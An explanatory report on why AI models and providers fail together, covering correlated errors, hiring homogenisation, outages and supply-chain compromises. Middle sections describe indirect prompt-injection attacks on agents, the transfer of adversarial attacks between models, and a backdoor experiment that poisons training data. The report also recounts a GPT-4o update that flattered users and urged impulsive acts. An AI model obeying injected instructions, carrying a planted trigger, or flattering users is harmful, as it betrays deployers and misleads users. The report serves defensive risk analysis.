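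In a more practical task, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Errors in the human ratings could explain some of this correlation, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every model's rating will look too high.

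Goel and colleagues found a similar link with accuracy. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average CAPA scores rose with accuracy on both sets of questions.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this trend. If the key is wrong and two models both choose the correct option, the researchers count a shared error. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions in 100. Those 2 questions make up 5% of the apparent errors for a model marked wrong on 40, but 40% for a model marked wrong on 5.

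Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected about 190,000 replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a program could compress two models' replies together. Compression exploits repeated patterns, so texts that compress well together have patterns in common. The researchers then shuffled the characters in each reply and used the result to remove similarities that came only from using the same characters. The remaining distance between two models reflects the order of the characters in their replies.

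Tieman and Markou tested the 38 models, which form 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts. Pairs that were further apart shared fewer failures. The partial rank correlation between distance and shared failure, holding accuracy and similarity of meaning fixed, averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure fell from 0.167 in the closest group of pairs to 0.086 in the group furthest apart. When the researchers grouped pairs by similarity of meaning instead, the rate barely changed, from 0.141 in the most similar group to 0.139 in the least similar.

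Although the rate halved, a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. The result also depends on the shuffling step. With only accuracy held fixed, the uncorrected compression distance had a correlation of +0.101 with shared failure, so a deployer who used it to look for independent models would tend to pick ones that fail together more often. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

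### Hard questions or similar models

Two models can share many errors just because some questions are harder than others, as with the hard tickets in the previous section. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for difficulty. It assumes that

chance that model j is right on question i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

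Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. After accounting for ability and difficulty, the baseline treats the models as independent.

On HELM, this removed most of the excess agreement, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models still fell into two clusters, which matched the models' origins, such as developer or model family, better than they matched strengths in particular subjects.

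The HELM result doesn't prove that those models are independent, because the researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models miss it. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

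A shared failure is equally bad for the retailer whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Using a different model might avoid a shared blind spot, but a ticket that is hard for every model may need better order records or a person to handle it.

### Programs that fail the same tests

A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They chose problems of medium difficulty and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

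Two programs that independently fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests will share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the actual overlap was above this expected number. The average was 2.04, which is high for problems with only ten ordinary tests. The score equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), so the average correlation was at least about 0.68. This correlation covers only programs that failed at least one test, so it isn't comparable with a correlation across all of a retailer's tickets.

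Overlap was also common on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. About 72% of pairs shared significantly more failures there than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. The researchers examined the programs by hand and found that even those that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

Majority voting among five programs raised the chance of passing every test from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, which implies that independence would have raised the chance to about 0.95. Voting among three programs achieved nearly the same proportion, 43%. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Those groups still passed more often, at 0.94, probably because the better models supplied more of the programs that survived the basic tests.

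Stronger models' mistakes overlapped less in this study, the opposite of the leaderboard trend. The overlap score was 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely on the same generic solutions, while stronger ones avoid the simpler errors. Twelve models are too few to overturn the leaderboard results, but the finding is a reason to doubt that better models always make more similar mistakes.

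### Why models err alike

Of the possible causes of shared mistakes, common training data has the best experimental support. In the 2022 experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues described earlier, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Frontier developers probably share a lot of data, since they all draw on public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors, as one would expect if they had learned from the same flawed public code. But outsiders can't check how far the training sets overlap unless developers disclose them. Ghanem suggests planting distinctive material in public sources to see which models pick it up.

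Similar training methods are another plausible cause. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models with this instruction training. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) found in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* that models' outputs can be much narrower than the material they learned from. For example, a model may write only positive reviews of a book that divided its readers. Kim and colleagues, summarising that research, report that the narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback. This is evidence of narrowing within a single model, and two models could narrow in different ways. Developers who want similar behaviour from their models may push them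 in the same direction, though nobody has shown how many shared errors this explains.

A developer can also train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. The new model may then learn the old one's mistakes along with its correct answers. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers, partly to exclude distillation within a company. But one company may still have trained its model on a rival's outputs, and outsiders would seldom know. Distillation could explain some of the similarity between providers, but that remains a conjecture. Two models that give nearly identical wrong answers might descend from the same model, share training data or be connected in some other way, and their answers alone don't show which.

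Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that models based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use, may not be different enough to restore diversity. The effect of architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard is hard to interpret, because models with the same architecture may also have a common origin.

### People judged by several systems

If several systems make the same mistakes, some people will get a bad result from all of them, which researchers call outcome homogenisation. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured it with a ratio:

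homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three will fail 0.1%. If they actually all fail 2%, the ratio is 20.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in commercial systems that processed images, speech and text, and found that some people received wrong results from every system. They also compared models with human judges and found a new kind of racial disparity. Both models and people were less accurate for some racial groups, but only the models showed racial differences in how their failures overlapped.

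*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real decisions, uses records from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants by how they played online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company's algorithms advised against 42% of applicants for the average position. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation every time. If each application had an independent 42% chance of a negative recommendation, this would happen to about one person in 6,000. The comparison is crude because applicants differ in ability and some positions are harder to get, but the researchers' own analysis also found that more people received only negative recommendations than chance would predict.

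Shared inputs probably contributed, since twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every algorithm, every applicant was recommended by at least one. But an applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. All the algorithms came from one company and none was a language model, so the numbers may not apply to hiring agents built on rival frontier models.

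Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When all 20 firms used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. Some of the applicants whom all 20 models rejected may have been unsuitable for the job.

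In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got jobs tended to get ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. The firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

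In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) are less worried about universal rejection. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person, which would leave that person no recourse. Changing the prompt produced some variety even with a single model.

This is reassuring about what a varied market could offer, but a person benefits only if a firm they deal with uses a model that decides in their favour. Every pymetrics applicant could have got a positive recommendation for some position, yet many didn't get one for any position they applied for. Enterprise spending on language models is concentrated in the equivalent of two or three providers, so many of the 50 models may seldom make decisions about anyone. Variety also has a drawback for customers. If a different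 prompt can reverse a decision, an honest refund claim may succeed at one shop and fail at another for no good reason.

It is less clear whether similar models make a whole social group more likely to be shut out. Hedden and Raghavan describe hypothetical markets in which sharing one algorithm makes this more likely, makes it less likely or has no effect. They accept, however, that fewer people have any chance of a job when one algorithm makes every decision, even if the same number of people are hired.

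### From benchmark questions to agents

The 60% figure from HELM applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that 60% of one agent's mistakes will also appear in another's. A support agent often has just two choices, to grant a refund or refuse it, so two such agents that are both wrong must have made the same mistake. The retailer needs to know how often both are wrong. Longer tasks can fail in more ways, so two agents could fail on the same job for unrelated reasons.

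Different prompts and harnesses may make agents on the same model less alike, but the evidence is mixed. Gorecki and Hardt got some variety by changing the prompt, while Nogueira and colleagues found that doing so barely changed which tests a program failed. Ron and colleagues tested coding agents in five harnesses, and the agents still made the same mistake in the same cases. Tieman and Markou, who tested models without tools or memory, expect that a harness could increase or reduce the differences between models.

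The leaderboard data also come from models available by early 2025, and newer models are more accurate. Shared failures can become rarer even as errors become more correlated. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of tickets, with a correlation of 0.3. Both fail on 8.8% of tickets, so the second model succeeds on 56% of the tickets the first one fails. If two better models each fail on 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, both fail on only 2.6%. Customers experience far fewer failures, but the second model now succeeds on slightly less than half of the tickets the first one fails.

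Similar errors are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models with errors like their own, not only those from their own family, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. *Scaling Sameness*, a post from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, therefore recommends testing agreement between agents before trusting it.

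The retailer can run such a test on its own tickets. If two models each fail on 1% of tickets, a sample of 5,000 should contain at most about one shared failure if their errors are independent, and about 15 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. That difference is large enough to detect, but someone has to establish the right answer to every ticket, including those on which the models agree. Checking only the disagreements would take much less work, but it would miss every case in which both models made the same mistake.

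## Attacks and provider changes that reach many agents at once

The shared mistakes described so far happen by accident. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, by finding text that makes a model misbehave and using it against every agent built on that model. Some attacks transfer, meaning text written for one model works on others. A provider can also affect every agent on a model at once, usually without meaning harm, by changing the model or the systems that serve it.

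### Instructions hidden in content

A support agent reads text from strangers, such as customers' messages, product reviews and web pages. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, hoping the agent will follow them. This can work because the model receives the retailer's policy and the customer's message as text in a single prompt. Developers train models to give priority to the deployer's instructions, but the right wording can overcome this learned tendency. The tendency is in the model's weights, so wording that works on one retailer's agent may well work on other agents that use the same model.

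The harm then depends on the rest of the agent, so retailers that use the same model could get different results from the same attack. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness can wait for approval before it carries out an action the model has selected. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the agent to refund $400 for a $30 kettle. If the agent can pay up to $500 on its own, the retailer loses the money. If the harness sends every refund above $50 to a member of staff, that person can see that the refund is more than the kettle cost. A filter might also remove the instruction before the model receives it.

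*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide this from the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

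The results also varied with the kind of agent. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it used business tools. Across all models, attacks succeeded most often against agents with business tools (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). The scenarios also differed, so these differences can't be attributed to the harness alone.

At these rates, participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who had to start again at every retailer might give up on attacking Opus, but when many retailers use the same model, the attacker can do the work once and reuse the result. One participant also reused nearly the same wording in 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

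Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns.

### Attacks that transfer to other models

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others.

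| Model on which the attacks first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that had worked once on a model did not always work on it again. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded about as often on other models as on Opus itself, so changing provider would have given little protection against them. But only 2.5% of all the attacks worked on Opus, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Against most of these attacks, a retailer would have gained far more by choosing a robust model than an unusual one.

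The 44–81% range comes from only 44 attacks, so each rate has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. If someone perfected an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus, it would also work on those weaker models.

A benchmark for web-browsing agents found the same imbalance. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) takes the tasks on which an attack took control of one model and measures the share on which it also took control of another. The average was 82.5% for attacks that worked on GPT-5 and 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

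In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks could transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. They used small open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 too, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT models were more susceptible partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, distillation can spread vulnerability to attacks as well as ordinary mistakes.

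More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, which could have been due to chance, between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar test scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability.

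### Poisoned training data

An attacker might also reach every agent on a model before anyone deploys it, by planting text that ends up in the model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much text this would take. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents teaching the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

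About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These results suggest that larger training sets may not make the attack harder, as they would if an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data.

The researchers did not test a model anywhere near the size of a frontier model. They also did not show that 250 documents in the initial training data could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code. They added the documents themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could get them past a provider's data filters. It also doesn't show whether the effect would survive a provider's later safety training, or whether the same documents could affect several providers'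 models, since each provider filters public text differently.

### When a provider changes something

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

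OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish the share of traffic affected, but because the release was complete, most ChatGPT conversations with GPT-4o probably used the new version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used GPT-4o.

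OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, much as CrowdStrike began to do with its rules after the 2024 crash. A trial like this catches faults that users dislike, but these users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT. A retailer whose agent used a fixed, dated version of the model would probably not have received the update. But a fixed version doesn't protect against faults in the systems that run it, as Anthropic's customers found later that year.

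Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and early September. Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared.

That fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. A change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

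Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. This affected fewer agent tasks than independent routing errors would have, but an affected task could go wrong from start to finish. If each request had a separate 16% chance of going to the wrong server, a task with 30 requests would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one such error.

Deployers who bought Claude through another company mostly escaped this fault. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A second host for the same model can therefore protect a retailer from some serving faults, with little change to its prompts.

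A second model from the same provider may not help. InfoQ (2025) reports that misconfigured servers corrupted some replies from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for nine. A compiler error affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. In its status-page log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic declared the whole incident over on 17 September, about six weeks after the routing fault began.

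Faults in a shared harness can look to users much like faults in the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that lowered the quality of its work. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, and told the model to write shorter replies. The bug lasted 15 days. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its own tests or everyday use. Companies that called Claude directly from their own harness were unaffected because the faults were in Anthropic's harness, not the model.

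Deployers may have to bear such losses themselves. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers. They consider losses from failures at model providers uninsurable for now and advise insurers to exclude them. A retailer could then be insured against its own agent's mistakes but not against a provider fault that hits thousands of retailers on the same day.

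### The gateway that everyone installed

A gateway makes it easier to leave a provider, but it is another component that many deployers share. LiteLLM is a free gateway package that developers install in their own systems. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its code.

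The attackers uploaded both versions to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the versions. LiteLLM estimated that they were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's duration is more credible because developers normally install LiteLLM at most about 2,000 times a minute, which would give no more than about 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes. The number of victims is unknown because one company's automated systems can download a package many times.

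A gateway needs an access key for every provider it calls, so a retailer that used three providers to avoid depending on one could have had all three keys stolen at once. Some companies were exposed without having chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework they used had installed it. Companies that had already fixed which version of LiteLLM they used were safe, as were those using its official container image, a ready-made copy of the software.

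LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that LiteLLM had accidentally published a master key in May and noticed the mistake, but failed to cancel the key. The attacker used it to get control of LiteLLM's code and publish a malicious version. This time the official container images were infected too, so using them, a precaution that had worked in March, could fail.

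Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was checking which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote in late October.

Gateways can also cause trouble without an attacker. In July 2026, a LiteLLM update stopped some Claude Code customers from getting the discount for cached text when they used Claude through Amazon. According to LiteLLM, daily spending rose two- to threefold for the customers who reported the fault. The replies were still correct, so the fault showed up only in the bill and the cache statistics.

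### One repair for everyone

A provider can fix a hosted model for all its users with a central update, just as it can spread a mistake to them. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, without users having to do anything. By contrast, PyPI could stop new downloads of the infected LiteLLM versions, but it couldn't remove copies already installed or recover stolen keys, so each affected company had to find its copies and replace its keys.

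Providers can also learn from attacks on any of their customers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each laboratory the attacks that had worked on its models. If the laboratory trains a model to resist them, every customer of that model benefits, including retailers too small to test for attacks themselves. Resistance can improve quickly. The attacks in the transfer test succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, an improvement in a new model helps only deployers who switch to it, and Kim found that most open-source developers left old models only after the provider had shut them down.

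Deployers can protect themselves from bad updates by waiting to install them. PyPI suggests a delay of, for example, three days for new package versions. This would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, since PyPI removed each within three hours. But a delay leaves known flaws open for longer, so PyPI recommends making exceptions for security fixes. Similarly, a retailer that stays on a fixed version of a model avoids unwanted changes in behaviour but misses improvements in resistance to attack.

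Central repair can begin only after someone notices the fault. PyPI blocked the March versions of LiteLLM 72 minutes after the first user report, because anyone who examined the code could see that it stole passwords. Slightly worse answers are harder to spot, and users complained about Claude for weeks in 2025 before Anthropic began to investigate. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised more gradual releases and said more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as its customers, which should help it notice such faults sooner.

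## Outages and withdrawn models

When a model becomes unavailable, the agents that call it get an error or no reply. Their deployers usually notice within minutes, whereas slightly worse answers can go unnoticed for weeks.

When a fallback is meant for outages, shared dependence on a data centre, network or gateway matters much more than similar errors. A second model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the retailer's current one can't catch any of them, but it can keep refunds going while the current model is down.

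A fallback triggered only by error codes would miss some service faults. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) divides gateway failures into "loud" ones, which produce error codes or crashes, and "silent" ones, which return the usual success code with damaged content. In one silent fault, a gateway merged two tool calls into one garbled instruction. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, a gateway company. Their catalogue has only five entries, so it can't show how common silent faults are.

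### Moving work to the backup

Suppose the main model stops answering while the retailer's agent is handling 100 conversations. The gateway must first detect the outage. An error code makes this easy, but a slow reply is ambiguous. A short timeout abandons requests that would have succeeded, and a long one leaves customers waiting. A circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a service after repeated failures and tries it again later, spares most customers the wait. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek (2026) advises companies to send regular test requests to the exact models they use instead of relying on the provider's status page.

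The gateway then translates each request into the backup's format and forwards it. The backup also needs the earlier conversation, or it will ask the customer to start again. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested this with 150 artificial conversations, each run five times. The user stated a fact in the first message, such as a favourite cuisine, and asked about it in the last, just as the main model failed. The backup recalled the fact in 744 of 750 runs when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and never when it forwarded only the last message.

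The second result was inevitable because the backup had no access to the fact. Pandey and Singh call forwarding only the last message the industry standard, but they also describe existing gateways as resending the same request to another provider. Most agents include the whole conversation in each request, so the backup would receive the history. A retailer is more likely to lose that history if it stores conversations on the provider's platform, which may be unreachable during the outage.

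Keeping copies elsewhere also has risks. In an early version of the test, 100 simultaneous conversations shared one store of histories, and the software mixed them up. The backup model recalled the right fact only about 28% of the time because it was often reading parts of other conversations. In a real support agent, the same mistake could show one customer another customer's address.

The backup must also be able to handle the extra requests. Providers limit how many requests a customer may send per minute, and an account that the retailer rarely uses may have a low limit. Pandey and Singh tried a free Gemini account with a limit of 15 requests a minute as a backup for 100 conversations. Their software retried every rejected request after exactly two seconds, so the requests kept arriving together, the account stayed over its limit, and the gateway eventually crashed.

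Their remedy was to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay:

wait = min(30, 2ᵃ + u) seconds

Here a is the number of earlier retries, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait is between one and two seconds, the second between two and three, and the fourth between eight and nine. This keeps retries from arriving all at once but doesn't add capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations would need almost seven minutes to get one reply each.

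Rivals can run out of capacity in the same way. If a provider with a share s of all traffic fails and its customers all move to other providers, traffic at the others rises by an average of

s / (1 − s)

According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic has 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs. If its share of traffic were the same and all of that traffic moved to other providers during an outage, their load would rise by 122%. Spending is only a rough guide to traffic, and the actual increase would be much smaller because few deployers have a tested backup. But the increase would grow as more deployers prepared one, so a backup that worked when one deployer tested it might fail when thousands switched to it at once.

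Losing a model can also leave an agent's task half finished. Tauschek points out that a failed agent request can lose minutes of work and several tool calls, while a failed chat request loses only one reply. Suppose the agent has refunded the kettle but loses its model before closing the ticket. If the backup starts the ticket again, it may pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the harness can save the agent's progress after each step and give each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a repeated request.

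Sometimes it is better not to switch models. A refund can usually wait three hours, so the retailer could put tickets in a queue or pass urgent ones to staff. A hospital agent that checks drug doses would need a quicker alternative, which could be a person.

### How often AI services go down

Public reports of trouble with AI services rose sharply in early 2026. Ookla, a company that measures internet services, analysed American reports to Downdetector, a site where users report problems. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the analysis covered 3.72 million reports about four AI services and two cloud services from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" on any day when a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports.

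The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Of those 51, Claude had 39, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two. Ookla counted a date twice if two services had trouble on it.

The number of reports needed for a day to qualify depends on the service's median. A service with a median of 20 reports a day needs 201, while one with a median of 2,000 needs 20,001. ChatGPT had four of the five largest days for any AI service, including one with about 68,000 reports, but its high median kept its count low. The figures therefore don't show that Claude was about 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT.

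Claude's growth further distorts its count of disruption days. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days into the period. The median of 471 daily totals is the 236th lowest, so Claude's median probably falls among its quietest days after July. By 2026 Claude had many more users to report each fault, but Ookla still compared their reports with this low median. Some of the 39 days may reflect popularity more than worse service. Claude's growth can't explain the whole rise, though, because the other three services had 12 disruption days between them, up from at most six a year earlier.

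Raw counts of outage reports would be no better for comparing services. According to Notebookcheck, when ChatGPT and Claude had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 reports in the United States and Claude at about 1,400, although Claude was down for longer.

Providers' own records measure lost time more directly. Anthropic reported that its Claude interface for developers was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. The Uptime Institute (2026), a research group that studies data centres, equates this to roughly 20 hours of disruption and says companies would usually consider it substandard. Notebookcheck cites an OpenAI figure of 99.64% for ChatGPT, though that is an application and not a developer interface. Providers also decide what to record as an incident.

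If a service with Anthropic's rate of downtime had an equally reliable backup that failed independently, both would be down for only about 12 minutes in 90 days. With a correlation of 0.1 between their outages, both would be down for about 2.2 hours, or 11 times as long. The backup would still cover almost nine-tenths of the first service's downtime.

### Clouds beneath the providers

Whether two services fail independently depends largely on the infrastructure they run on. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. These problems have little to do with how a model was trained, so two very different models can share them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classifies 156 severe incidents, recommends automatic failover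 to speed up recovery.

One such incident hit OpenAI on 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) traces it to an infrastructure supplier, whose maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than intended and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI began sending work elsewhere about an hour later, and service first recovered after three and a half hours. Then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with requests, began dropping traffic in other regions. In all, ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the developer interface had trouble for nearly seven hours.

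Cloud maintenance also caused an outage when it shut down one of OpenAI's regional databases. OpenAI says the remaining databases couldn't carry the full load, so requests slowed down or failed. A backup in another region therefore needs spare capacity. Retries can make the shortage worse. In another incident, OpenAI found that retries temporarily increased traffic to the service.

A fault in a large cloud can disrupt many companies. In October 2025, an error in Amazon's cloud left one of its main databases without a working network address in a large American region. Tauschek reports that the trouble spread to other Amazon services, lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat. A retailer using GPT as its main model and a different model on Amazon's cloud as its backup could have lost access to both.

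Using two cloud companies doesn't always prevent a shared outage. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services failed for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that carries internet traffic and runs AI models, also lost several services because its storage system depended on a third party that failed during the Google incident. Cloudflare's customers may not have known about that dependency.

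However, a service that depends on a large cloud can stay up during an outage there. Netflix kept running when Amazon's storage service failed in 2017 because its engineers had designed it to tolerate failures of individual components.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. Outages are common, but Walker called it unusual for all three to be down at once (*Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). The UTC times below come from provider statements and monitoring reports compiled by Tauschek, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The length of Grok's outage comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

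| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | Outage at a Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, when OpenAI applied a fix | Routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None, as Google confirmed no incident |

OpenAI recorded further errors in ChatGPT and Codex later that day. The evidence for a Gemini outage consists of user complaints and outside monitoring.

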